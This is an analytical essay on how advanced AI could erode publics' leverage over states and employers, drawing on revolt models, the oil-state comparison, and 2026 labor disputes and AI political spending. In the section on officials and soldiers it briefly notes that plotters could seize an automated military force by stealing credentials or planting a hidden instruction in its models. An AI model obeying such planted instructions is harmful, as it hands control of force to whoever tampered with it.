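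They draw on the historian Charles Tilly to apply this to the state. Rulers who wanted a motivated army and a skilled workforce had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection works only because most people pay without much force. The economy has a similar loop. People have money mainly because they work, and their spending largely determines what companies make. In the United States, labor has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending.

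Earlier machines replaced only narrow tasks, so they did not break this loop. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI systems might do both the arithmetic and the thinking around it. Nobody would need to plan this result, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a government would worry about falling behind its rivals.

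People could lose leverage without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which citizens grow richer and still vote, but officials rely on AI systems to advise on laws, write them and explain what they mean. In the harsher outcome, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

The dividend discussed earlier as one possible founding term, which would tax AI profits and pay everyone a share, would help with income but might weaken publics' leverage further. Kulveit and colleagues object that it would make citizens depend on the state just when the state had stopped depending on them.

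The argument overstates the value of dependence in one respect, because a ruler who needs people's labor has a reason to control them as well as a reason to please them. Wood found that employers in South Africa and El Salvador relied on coercion for decades, until organized unrest cut into their profits. Automation would remove the need for labor that makes workers' leverage possible, but workers have also had to organize to gain that leverage.

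### Officials and soldiers

Even a ruler who has never faced a real election relies on clerks, tax collectors, police and troops, any of whom can stall, leak information, resign or refuse to shoot. Size helps a protest movement partly because a big crowd is likely to include relatives of these people.

AI could weaken this check in several ways. Drones and robots that followed one person's orders would have no family ties to the crowd. A government could save a copy of a model that had proved loyal and reinstall it whenever a newer one behaved differently, which it can't do with human guards. Coups might also get easier. Plotters now have to persuade or deceive many officers, but they might take over an automated force by stealing the right credentials or planting a hidden instruction. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with good enough surveillance could predict unrest and stop it before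 it put any pressure on the government.

Soldiers have obeyed terrible orders many times, so human refusal has never been a dependable safeguard. An automated army would still need engineers, chips, electricity and spare parts, but the ruler would depend on a much smaller group of people, including the developers and compute holders discussed in the previous section. Even developers might not matter for long, since the Pentagon could keep running the Claude models it had already installed without Anthropic's help.

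An army of people needs thousands of them to go along with its orders, and developers could try to rebuild that check by training models to refuse unlawful ones. But after the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, the Pentagon could exclude an American company for doing that. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen doesn't restore the check either, because one officer at a screen could satisfy a rule that a human must be involved.

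### The comparison with oil states

A few governments, known as rentier states, get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from their people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy with these states. They argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people may bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, or may be able to affect who holds power. A government with oil has less need of taxpayers, so it has less reason to pay for schools, roads and honest courts.

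Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply a similar share in rich countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had arrived. They expect it to be worse than the oil version, because oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and because people are still needed to pump and guard it.

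The comparison with oil states is imperfect, because most of their governments own the oil or take most of the profit directly, whereas AI profits go first to private companies. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, point out that multinational companies already move profits to low-tax countries. A government could therefore lose its wage tax revenue without receiving the AI money that is supposed to make it indifferent to its citizens.

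The loss could be large. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labor, as a share of the whole economy:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much people cut back on taxed work as the tax rises. With an invented value of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the maximum is about 46 percent of the economy if capital gets 40 percent of income, and under 10 percent if capital gets 90 percent. A country that hosts the leading developers might make up the difference from their profits, and could then become something like a rentier state. A country that only buys AI services might go broke. Its government would still be less attentive to citizens, because it would be trying to please lenders and foreign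 companies.

Irwin and colleagues propose that countries tax AI services where people use them, as a percentage added to the bill. They would exempt sales between businesses, so the revenue would come from final customers. The government would then keep some interest in whether ordinary people had money to spend, although if that money came from the government, the tax would only return part of it.

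### Does oil actually weaken democracy?

The case that oil money makes rulers neglect their people is weaker than popular accounts suggest. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman, and Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that shows why. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, slightly over $8,000 per person a year, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor.

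Both rulers had oil money, so oil can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil income build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway avoided the harms of oil wealth for a different reason. It had been a stable democracy with competent officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

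Cross-country evidence on whether oil undermines democracy is disputed. Comparing oil states with other states is misleading if the oil states had weak institutions before drilling began. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore used long historical records to compare countries with themselves as their dependence on oil and minerals changed. They found no link between that dependence and the undermining of democracy or less complete transitions to it. But Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's analysis in *The big oil change*. Hundreds of academic studies on the question had appeared since 2001 by the time Ross (2015) published *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*

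Some of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Oil might help dictators stay in power without bringing down democracies, and Ross's strongest claim about regimes is about dictators. If he is right, the oil record is more worrying for people in China than for people in the United States. This doesn't settle the AI question, because oil has never replaced a police force, as advanced AI might.

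### When a revolt pays

Eibl and Hertog's explanation for Oman depends on what makes a threat of revolt credible. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democratization includes a simple explanation of this, which Acemoglu sets out in his 2026 lectures.

Let a country's total income be 1. The elite gets a share $T$, and everyone else, "the public" here, gets $1-T$. The public can revolt, and in the model a revolt always succeeds. It destroys a share $M$ of the economy for good, and the public keeps whatever is left, $1-M$. The same people divide the income in both cases, so their number cancels out, and so does the length of time, because both arrangements last forever. Revolt pays when

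$$1-M > 1-T,$$

which is the same as $T > M$. The public gains from revolt if the elite's share is bigger than the share that the fighting would destroy. Very unequal countries are therefore more exposed to it.

The assumption that revolts always succeed has to go if the subject is automated policing. The textbook model does not include a chance of failure, so what follows is an addition to it. Let $Q$ be the chance that a revolt succeeds, and assume that the public gets nothing if it fails. Revolt now pays when

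$$Q(1-M) > 1-T.$$

Suppose the elite gets 60 percent of income and a revolt would destroy 40 percent of the total. The public has 0.4 now and would have 0.6 after winning, so a revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, $Q$, exceeds 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Few uprisings have a chance of success that high.

Now suppose that automation has raised the elite's share to 90 percent, and that a revolt would destroy half of the economy. The public has 0.1 now and would have 0.5 after winning. It has so little to lose that a chance of winning just over 0.2 makes revolt worthwhile. But if automated policing cuts that chance to 0.1, revolt is worth 0.05 on average, which is less than the 0.1 that the public already has. The threat of revolt disappears, even though inequality is far worse than in the first case.

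Automation makes revolt more tempting by raising $T$, but it can also make revolt hopeless by lowering $Q$. Its effect on $M$ is unclear. An economy that runs on machines might keep going after a change of rulers, because it would rely on few skilled people who could flee or refuse to work. But it might also depend on a few data centers that the losing side could wreck as it lost power.

Lower odds of a successful revolt also reduce how much the elite must offer, well before they remove the threat. The table holds $T$ at 0.9 and $M$ at 0.5 and shows how much extra income the elite must give the public each year to make it indifferent between revolt and peace.

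| Chance that a revolt succeeds | What revolt is worth to the public | What the elite must add to the public's 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | Nothing |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | Nothing |

Even if failed rebels kept half of their old income instead of getting nothing, a 0.1 chance of success would be slightly too low to make revolt worthwhile. The required chance would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11.

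A bigger simplification is treating the public as one person. Each rebel risks prison or worse and adds almost nothing to the odds of success. Acemoglu avoids this problem by assuming that citizens share the gains of a revolution equally. His model therefore leaves out the personal risk of joining, which surveillance can raise even where it doesn't make the army stronger. In a democracy, $Q$ might stand for the chance that a mass strike or a campaign of refusal forces the government to give way.

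### Why the elite gives up votes instead of money

Handing over money is cheaper for the elite than handing over power. A democracy lets the majority set whatever tax it likes, so, as in the prize committee's model, the elite extends the vote only when nobody would believe its promise to keep paying. Acemoglu's lectures put a value on that promise, given that the elite pays only in years when the public manages to organize. Suppose that a payment next year is worth 90 percent as much to people as the same payment now, and that the public can organize in one year out of ten. By his formula, the elite's promise is worth

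$$1 - 0.9 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.19$$

of a payment that arrived every year. If the public could organize in eight years out of ten, the figure would be 0.82. That fits the committee's explanation of Germany's welfare state in the 1880s.

The AI version is worse for the public. If both sides expect automated policing to make this the public's last opportunity to organize, the chance of organizing again is zero, so the promise is worth only this year's payment of 0.1.

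Acemoglu also considers a bargain in which the public threatens to revolt at its next opportunity if the elite stops paying in quiet years. This threat makes bigger promises believable, up to a limit, but only if the public will have another opportunity to revolt.

In a later version of the model, the elite can always repress the public successfully, but doing so lowers everyone's income. Greater inequality gives the public more reason to revolt, but it also means the elite would lose more under democracy, so the elite will pay more for repression. Acemoglu concludes that democracy arises at intermediate levels of inequality. An AI transition might raise inequality and make repression cheaper at the same time, and in this model both changes make the elite more willing to repress.

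Acemoglu describes the evidence for this theory as partial and writes that "much remains to be done". He also lists rival theories, including one in which elites extended the vote because they profited from an educated workforce, a motive that would disappear if machines did the educated work. Another limit is that the models describe dictatorships. In a country that already votes, the question is how long the vote keeps its value after the threat behind it has faded, and the models leave this out by assuming that democracy is permanent.

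### Power without work

Retired people are evidence that political power does not simply follow economic usefulness. Most of them pay little tax on wages, cannot strike and will never be drafted, yet politicians in rich democracies are very nervous about cutting their pensions, because there are many pensioners and they vote. A vote counts the same whatever the voter earns. If AI did most of the work, people without jobs would be a majority of the electorate, which pensioners have never been.

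Pensioners, however, have the support of workers, who have parents, expect to grow old themselves and tend to think of a pension as earned. Unemployed people can vote too, but governments cut their benefits with much less fear. So the vote protects people outside the workforce best when they are numerous and others see their claim as fair. A jobless majority would be numerous, but it is harder to guess whether its members would agree on what they were owed.

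Money can also cancel out votes. Acemoglu describes a model, built with Robinson, in which a small elite can buy influence through lobbying and other means, while democracy gives the public a fixed advantage. If that advantage is worth 10 units of political power and each unit of the elite's money buys 2, the elite spends 5 more than it did under dictatorship and gets its way exactly as often as before. A smaller elite is more likely to win because each member gains more from spending. This is a concern with advanced AI because a handful of developers and compute holders would be such an elite.

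The exact cancellation depends on money buying as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If democratic rules make influence more expensive, for instance by limiting campaign spending, the vote does change results. Acemoglu also reports research in which democracies collected more tax than other governments, but democracy had a much smaller effect on inequality, or none. This is consistent with votes mattering and money offsetting some of the gains.

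Votes also have to be enforced. The prize committee at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says democracies tend to last because people build parties and unions that they would lose in a coup, and because the public controls the military better than before. As evidence, it notes that all 27 countries classed as democracies in 1920 in one dataset were also democracies in 2020, although comparing only those two dates misses interruptions such as Vichy rule in France.

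Unions are worth less to their members if automation lets employers do without those members. Automation would also affect the public's control over an army, which rests partly on the soldiers, because an election loser can stay in office only if they take the loser's side. With automated forces, that control would rest on whoever could change their instructions. The value of the vote would then depend on who may command advanced systems, so a society would need to settle that founding term before machines replaced the soldiers.

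### AI as a tool for organizing

In Acemoglu's model, the public's strength rises and falls with its ability to act together, and AI might help with that. It could find people with the same grievance, translate between them, summarize what thousands of members want and draft a demand overnight. Kulveit and colleagues propose investing in tools for collective bargaining, and in AI delegates that would represent a person's interests at the speed companies and agencies will be working. If such tools let the public organize in one year out of two instead of one out of ten, the elite's promise would be worth 0.55 instead of 0.19 under the formula above.

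The police and the companies would have the same tools, and the public might have to rent access from the developer it was bargaining with. A union would be unwise to plan a campaign against a developer on that developer's servers. Models that anyone can download would be safer, if they were good enough.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine consider the much more ambitious possibility that AI might make coordination so easy that people could avoid harmful competition altogether. They would welcome this but don't expect it in time, since they think AI will start replacing workers before it transforms institutions. They also doubt that peaceful publics can rely on the Omani route, because a ruler who gives in to a threat of revolt can return to repression later, and a state with advanced AI could detect nearly all serious threats early.

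They place their hope in choosing which technologies to build. One of their examples is the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small class of chariot warriors had the weapons and dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and both power and wealth became more evenly spread. Today's most capable AI models resemble bronze, because training them takes enormous numbers of chips. Cheap models that ran on ordinary computers and kept their owners useful would be closer to iron. But the analogy doesn't cover the worst case, because iron weapons still needed people to use them, and advanced AI might not.

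### How much had changed by late 2026

Labor figures from 2026 show an effect on some young workers but little sign of a general one. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Irwin and colleagues had cited earlier research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as showing a 16 percent rise in unemployment in exposed early-career roles, with no change for experienced workers. But lower employment in particular jobs doesn't necessarily mean higher unemployment, since a graduate who isn't hired as a programmer may be working somewhere else.

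A gap like this could have other causes, such as companies that hired too many people a few years earlier and then stopped recruiting. Still, it fits Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that employers would stop investing in people for tasks they thought machines would soon take over. If that is the cause, workers could start losing bargaining power before machines were good enough to replace them.

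For now, states still depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and police. Taxes in rich countries still come mainly from workers' pay and spending, and the revenue of the leading AI developers is small compared with what the US government collects. No government has replaced its army or police with machines. Publics therefore still have most of the leverage they have had in the past.

Employment figures may be a poor warning that publics are losing leverage, because the different kinds of dependence on them may fade at different times. A government could automate surveillance and much of its security apparatus while nearly everyone still had a job. In the model, $Q$ would fall before $T$ had risen much. Kulveit and colleagues suggest directly tracking AI's role in security forces, courts and policymaking, as well as its share of the economy.

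## What leverage do unions and AI company employees have?

If people lose leverage as machines take over their work, those who build AI models and chips should be among the last to lose it. In 2026, memory-chip workers in South Korea used theirs to win a share of the profits from the AI boom, and OpenAI's president dropped half of a political donation after his staff objected. Neither group gained a say over how fast companies build AI or who controls it, the terms that matter most in an AI transition.

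### Power from the job and power from the union

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two kinds of worker power in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000). Structural power comes from workers' place in the economy, and associational power comes from the organizations they form, such as unions and parties. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divided structural power into marketplace power and workplace power. Workers have marketplace power when their skills are scarce or they can easily find other work. They have workplace power when a few of them can halt much more production than their own.

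Marketplace power gives workers a better fallback if talks fail, while workplace power leaves the employer with a worse one. Organization lets workers use either kind of power together, since one engineer staying home puts little pressure on an employer. Silver also described how employers respond to strong workers by moving production elsewhere or automating it. The more damage a group of workers can do by stopping work, the more its employer gains from replacing them.

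### Who could stop AI development?

Researchers at frontier developers have a great deal of marketplace power because rivals compete to hire them. But a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic continues the work there. To slow the whole field, researchers at several companies would have to stop work at once, which requires organization, and few of them belong to a union.

The case for workplace leverage is stronger for chip workers. Nearly 48,000 people, 38 percent of Samsung Electronics' workforce in South Korea, signed up to strike for 18 days from 21 May 2026. Samsung is the largest maker of DRAM, a type of memory chip that AI data centers need in huge quantities. Reuters' *What are Samsung union workers demanding* (2026) cited an analyst's estimate that the strike could disrupt 3 to 4 percent of global DRAM supply. But in AFP's *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung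 Electronics* (2026), an analyst at the research firm TrendForce expected memory production to stay at full capacity because the plants are so automated.

A maintenance engineer who joined Samsung's 2024 strike disagreed with that view of the plants. He told Mint, in *The new threat to the chip industry*, that he often dealt with five or more equipment problems in a shift, and that without engineers dozens of errors can occur in a single step. Samsung said the strike had not affected production. The engineer and the company both had an interest in their answers, and the 2026 dispute did not show who was right because the two sides reached a deal hours before the walkout.

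Some Samsung employees would have had to work even during a full strike, because a court had partly granted the company's request for an injunction and ruled that some production facilities must keep essential staff. Samsung told the union that this meant 7,087 people. The government could also have used emergency mediation powers to halt the strike. Chips make up about 35 percent of South Korea's exports, so a long strike would have hurt the whole country. That gave the workers leverage, but it also gave the government a strong reason to stop the strike.

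Electricians and builders can delay new capacity. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reported that a strike by drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete disrupted work on new Samsung and SK Hynix plants in June 2026. Builders can't replace those deliveries with wet concrete from another continent. But a strike on a building site leaves existing data centers running, so it would affect the next generation of models more than the present one. Building workers also earn their living from the boom, and American building unions have generally welcomed data centers.

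Data-center staff could do damage more directly, though perhaps not quickly. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, most of them from hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. Someone still has to replace broken parts, so a long strike would gradually reduce the number of working machines, but a strike of a few days might do very little.

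### What strikes have won

Only some of the recent disputes were about AI replacing workers. In the chip industry, workers mainly wanted more of the money that AI was bringing in.

| Dispute | Stoppage | Main demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | 148 days | Better pay, minimum staffing, limits on AI | Studios may not make writers use AI and must disclose AI material they hand to writers |
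| Hollywood actors, 2023 | 118 days | Better pay, limits on AI | Consent and pay rules for digital copies of actors |
| Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, 2024 | 3 days | A 77 percent raise over six years, a ban on automation | A raise of about 62 percent, no full automation, and staffing guarantees for some new machines |
| SK Hynix, South Korea, 2025 | None, after a first mass protest | Profit bonuses without a cap | 10 percent of operating profit for ten years |
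| Samsung, South Korea, 2026 | None | 15 percent of operating profit, no cap | 10.5 percent of the chip division's profit |
| Micron, Taoyuan, Taiwan, 2026 | One day, by a handful of workers | 15 percent of operating profit and a bonus of 83 months' pay | A companywide bonus with no fixed share of profit |

Samsung workers' marketplace power came from higher pay at a rival, SK Hynix. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix strikes deal with workers on wage increase, bonus cap removal* (2025) reported that 95.4 percent of union representatives approved the deal. Some SK Hynix employees then became entitled to bonuses worth nearly 30 times their base salary, according to *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company* (Liu and Seo, 2026). Samsung's union said many of its members had left for SK Hynix, and the pay gap also brought the union a surge of new members.

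This organization proved fragile. More than 80 percent of voters in Samsung's largest union, whose members mostly make chips, approved the deal, but only about a fifth did in a smaller union with more workers from other divisions, Jacobs reports in *Samsung averts strike with $340,000 bonuses for semiconductor workers*. Some memory workers could expect 100 times the bonus of colleagues elsewhere in the company. Within weeks, the largest union had lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of the workforce, Fan (2026) reports in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*.

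Workers at Micron's Taoyuan plant made memory chips during the same shortage and did much worse. The Straits Times' *Micron workers at Taiwan plant vote to strike over bonuses* reported that 1,994 of the 2,012 union members who voted in October supported a strike. More than 2,000 planned to stop work on 22 October, but only a handful did. The day before, Micron had signed an agreement with a separate union at its larger plant in Taichung. The Straits Times' *Handful of Micron workers strike in Taiwan* reported that the agreement's terms were confidential.

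Micron then announced quarterly bonuses for employees worldwide. KSL's *Micron unveils global profit-linked bonus plan after Taiwan union pressure* explains that the formula subtracts planned spending on plants and equipment from profit, so payments could stay low while the company expands. In November, the Taoyuan union left the talks and called the result "our defeat", according to UA.News' *Micron union in Taiwan ends profit-sharing talks*. The union claimed workers had to give up the right to future disputes to receive the new benefits. Micron denied this.

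The two cases suggest that a chip shortage gives workers little leverage unless they can act together. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Micron had already offered a one-off bonus of up to 68 months' pay, which gave Taoyuan workers more to lose from a long fight than the word "defeat" implies.

### Rules for a workplace or for the technology?

The Hollywood unions have won the most detailed rules on AI. The writers' 2023 settlement guaranteed regulations on AI, according to a news report republished by Rutgers University's labor school. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, credited its long strike with winning its first consent and payment rules for AI. Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026 without striking.

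The Writers Guild of America gained little on AI in its new contract. The union's summary lists one main addition to the 2023 protections. A studio must notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the union may then request a discussion, which can include payment. The union has no right to refuse the license or insist on a share. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

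The actors did better, winning an outside judge and a financial penalty that the White House Accord lacks. Under their contract, a producer who wants a synthetic performer, meaning a character that AI generates without copying a particular actor, must show that it adds "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains that the comparison is with both a live union actor and a digital copy of one. If the union and the producer disagree, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human performer would have earned. There is no agreed definition of "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may end up deciding what it means.

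A clause about strikes may matter even more. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that studios may not use a digital copy of a performer to replace that performer during a strike. This protects some of the leverage the actors would need to renew the contract. The clause, as TheWrap describes it, covers copies of real people, so a wholly synthetic replacement might fall outside it.

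Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the writers agreed to the extra year to get more money for their health fund. In the actors' talks, the studios asked for it, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed once the studios had made it worthwhile. The extra year was a real concession, because ChatGPT had existed for less than four years when the actors ratified their contract in June 2026.

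These rules bind only particular employers. A studio that signed the writers' contract must report its licensing deals, but a developer that gets scripts some other way has no duty under the contract. The dockworkers' agreement doesn't apply to ports on the Pacific coast or in Rotterdam. Customers can also go elsewhere. Sean Astin, the actors' union president, acknowledged in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch".

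American labor law helps keep union contracts this narrow. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but the Supreme Court held in *First National Maintenance* (1981) that a company need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons. A developer could make a similar argument about its decision to train a larger model. Its staff could more easily demand higher pay for the work, or protection for anyone who refused to do it, than a vote on whether to train the model.

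Unions can demand a say in whether companies automate. Hyundai's union demanded that the company get workers' consent before investing in new technology, and said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". Its members held a three-day partial strike in July 2026, mainly over bonuses, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). Opposition lawmakers in South Korea want to restrict such disputes to working conditions. If the union won its demand, it could veto automation in Hyundai's factories, but other carmakers could still buy the robots.

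A stoppage by the chip workers would hurt AI development most, but their deals may give them a growing financial interest in it moving quickly. A Samsung engineer whose bonus depends on memory profits loses money if developers build fewer data centers. Many AI developers' employees have the same interest because they own shares in their companies.

### Revolts and letters inside the AI companies

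The most successful employee action at an AI developer so far defended its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

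OpenAI's employees had a nearly perfect bargaining position in 2023. They had an excellent fallback, the company would have been almost worthless without them, and nearly all of them acted at the same time. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. But they used their power to remove directors of a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors. This weakened one of the few bodies with the authority to restrain an AI developer, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about relying on staff to do so.

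In 2026, OpenAI employees criticized a political donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman, as an attempt to block AI regulation. He and his wife had planned to give $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, and had given the first half in 2025. Brockman said he had made the donation in a personal capacity. In June 2026, he told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

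Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, draws on internal Slack messages and credits the staff for the reversal. According to Emarat Al Youm, an Emirati newspaper that summarized the article, employees warned that the donation was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talent to competitors such as Anthropic. This is another example of marketplace power, here applied to a political question. Bad publicity may also have played a part. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit said the decision came after the committee helped defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a congressional primary.

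The concession was small compared with the founding terms of an AI transition. Brockman kept his job, Leading the Future kept its first $25 million and its other donors, and OpenAI did not promise to support any particular law. In July, some employees went further and said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival committee.

Also in July 2026, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter in which more than 1,200 signatories asked Washington to support work on slowing AI research. The demand was about the technology itself, and employees made it together across companies, as any attempt by staff to slow the whole field would require. But the signatories asked a government to act, which places little burden on their employers.

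Company leaders later adopted some of the same language. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, proposing outside evaluators inside each developer, industry coordination on pace and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whether or not others followed. Altman agreed that developers should pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the Indian news agency ANI reported, while Zuckerberg suggested that an industrywide slowdown was unnecessary. The summer's break-ins happened between the letter and these statements, so the letter's influence is hard to isolate. The Accord that all three companies signed later that month does not mention pace.

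Companies can withdraw concessions to staff. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage. Google let its Maven contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. Google's employees had no agreement they could enforce, unlike the actors, who can go to arbitration until their agreement ends in 2030.

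### How long will staff leverage last?

Developers report that their models already do much of the work employees used to do. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

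OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But according to Help Net Security, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. In an outside test, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

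These figures matter because staff lose bargaining power as models become able to do more of the research without them. Suppose a year of research is worth 100 to a developer and its staff together, the staff could get 30 elsewhere, and the developer could achieve only 10 without them. If the two sides split the gain from working together equally, the staff receive $(100 + 30 - 10)/2$, or 60. If models could achieve 50 alone, the staff would get 40. At 70, they would get 30, which is what rivals would pay. Rivals would have better models too, so their offer would probably also fall. If it dropped to 10 while the developer's models could achieve 70 alone, the staff would get 20.

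A developer may still depend on its staff even when models do most of the work. If people do only a fifth of the work, but that fifth includes choosing experiments and noticing wrong results, the other four-fifths may be worth very little without them. Staff could then keep most of their leverage until models can do nearly all the steps, and lose it quickly after that. The 26 percent figure is therefore more informative than the 80 percent one, because leading a project is closer to what the company would have to do without its people.

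Even before that point, the leverage may shift to fewer people. A developer that depends on 50 researchers can pay them enough to stay much more easily than one that depends on 2,000. Fewer employees would also see what the company was doing, so fewer could warn outsiders. Staff who want lasting terms have reason to ask soon for enforceable ones, such as legal protection for whistleblowers or a contractual right to refuse certain work.

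### What union federations ask for

Union federations concentrate on AI in the workplace. In *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025), the AFL-CIO, the main American federation, asked for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, more transparency and training, and a voice for workers in AI research and development. In Europe, a leading union body wants legislation that regulates how employers use AI and gives workers a say in introducing it, according to The Straits Times. These demands would help people whose employers buy AI systems. Apart from the request for a voice in research and development, they would have little effect on how fast developers build AI or who controls it.

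Union federations have joined discussions of AI policy more often than they have helped draft it. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, and the Writers Guild's Meredith Stiehm joined Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. The senators were gathering ideas for legislation, and no comprehensive AI law followed. Unions had no reported part in the main agreements of 2026.

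The European Union gives unions a stronger formal role. European federations of unions and employers can negotiate an agreement and ask the EU to make it binding law. The EU got its first rules on parental leave and part-time work this way in the 1990s. In 2020, such federations signed an agreement on digital technology that included human control over AI at work, but left their national members to carry it out. The European Trade Union Confederation has since called for a directive, which would oblige member states to legislate.

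The EU's AI Act offers workers less than that. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, employers will have to inform workers before using such a system on them, but won't need their consent. The negotiated route also depends on employers being willing to talk. They had good reason to in the 1990s, because they expected the European Commission to propose its own law if the negotiations failed.

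## Can voters change the terms?

Employers negotiate more seriously when they expect a legislature to act without them, and in a democracy voters choose the legislature. In the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, which filled every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, Democrats took both chambers from President Trump's Republicans. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In January 2027, the companies that signed the White House Accord will face a new Congress that had no part in it.

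### Two camps of AI money

Two rival networks tried to shape that Congress through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Each network has an arm for each party. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reported that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups.

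NDTV Profit carried these figures in the days after the vote:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a lower total of $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, but it leaves out state races such as the election for governor of Florida, on which Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, of which $47 million went to other committees. Adding these transfers to what those committees then spent counts the same dollars twice.

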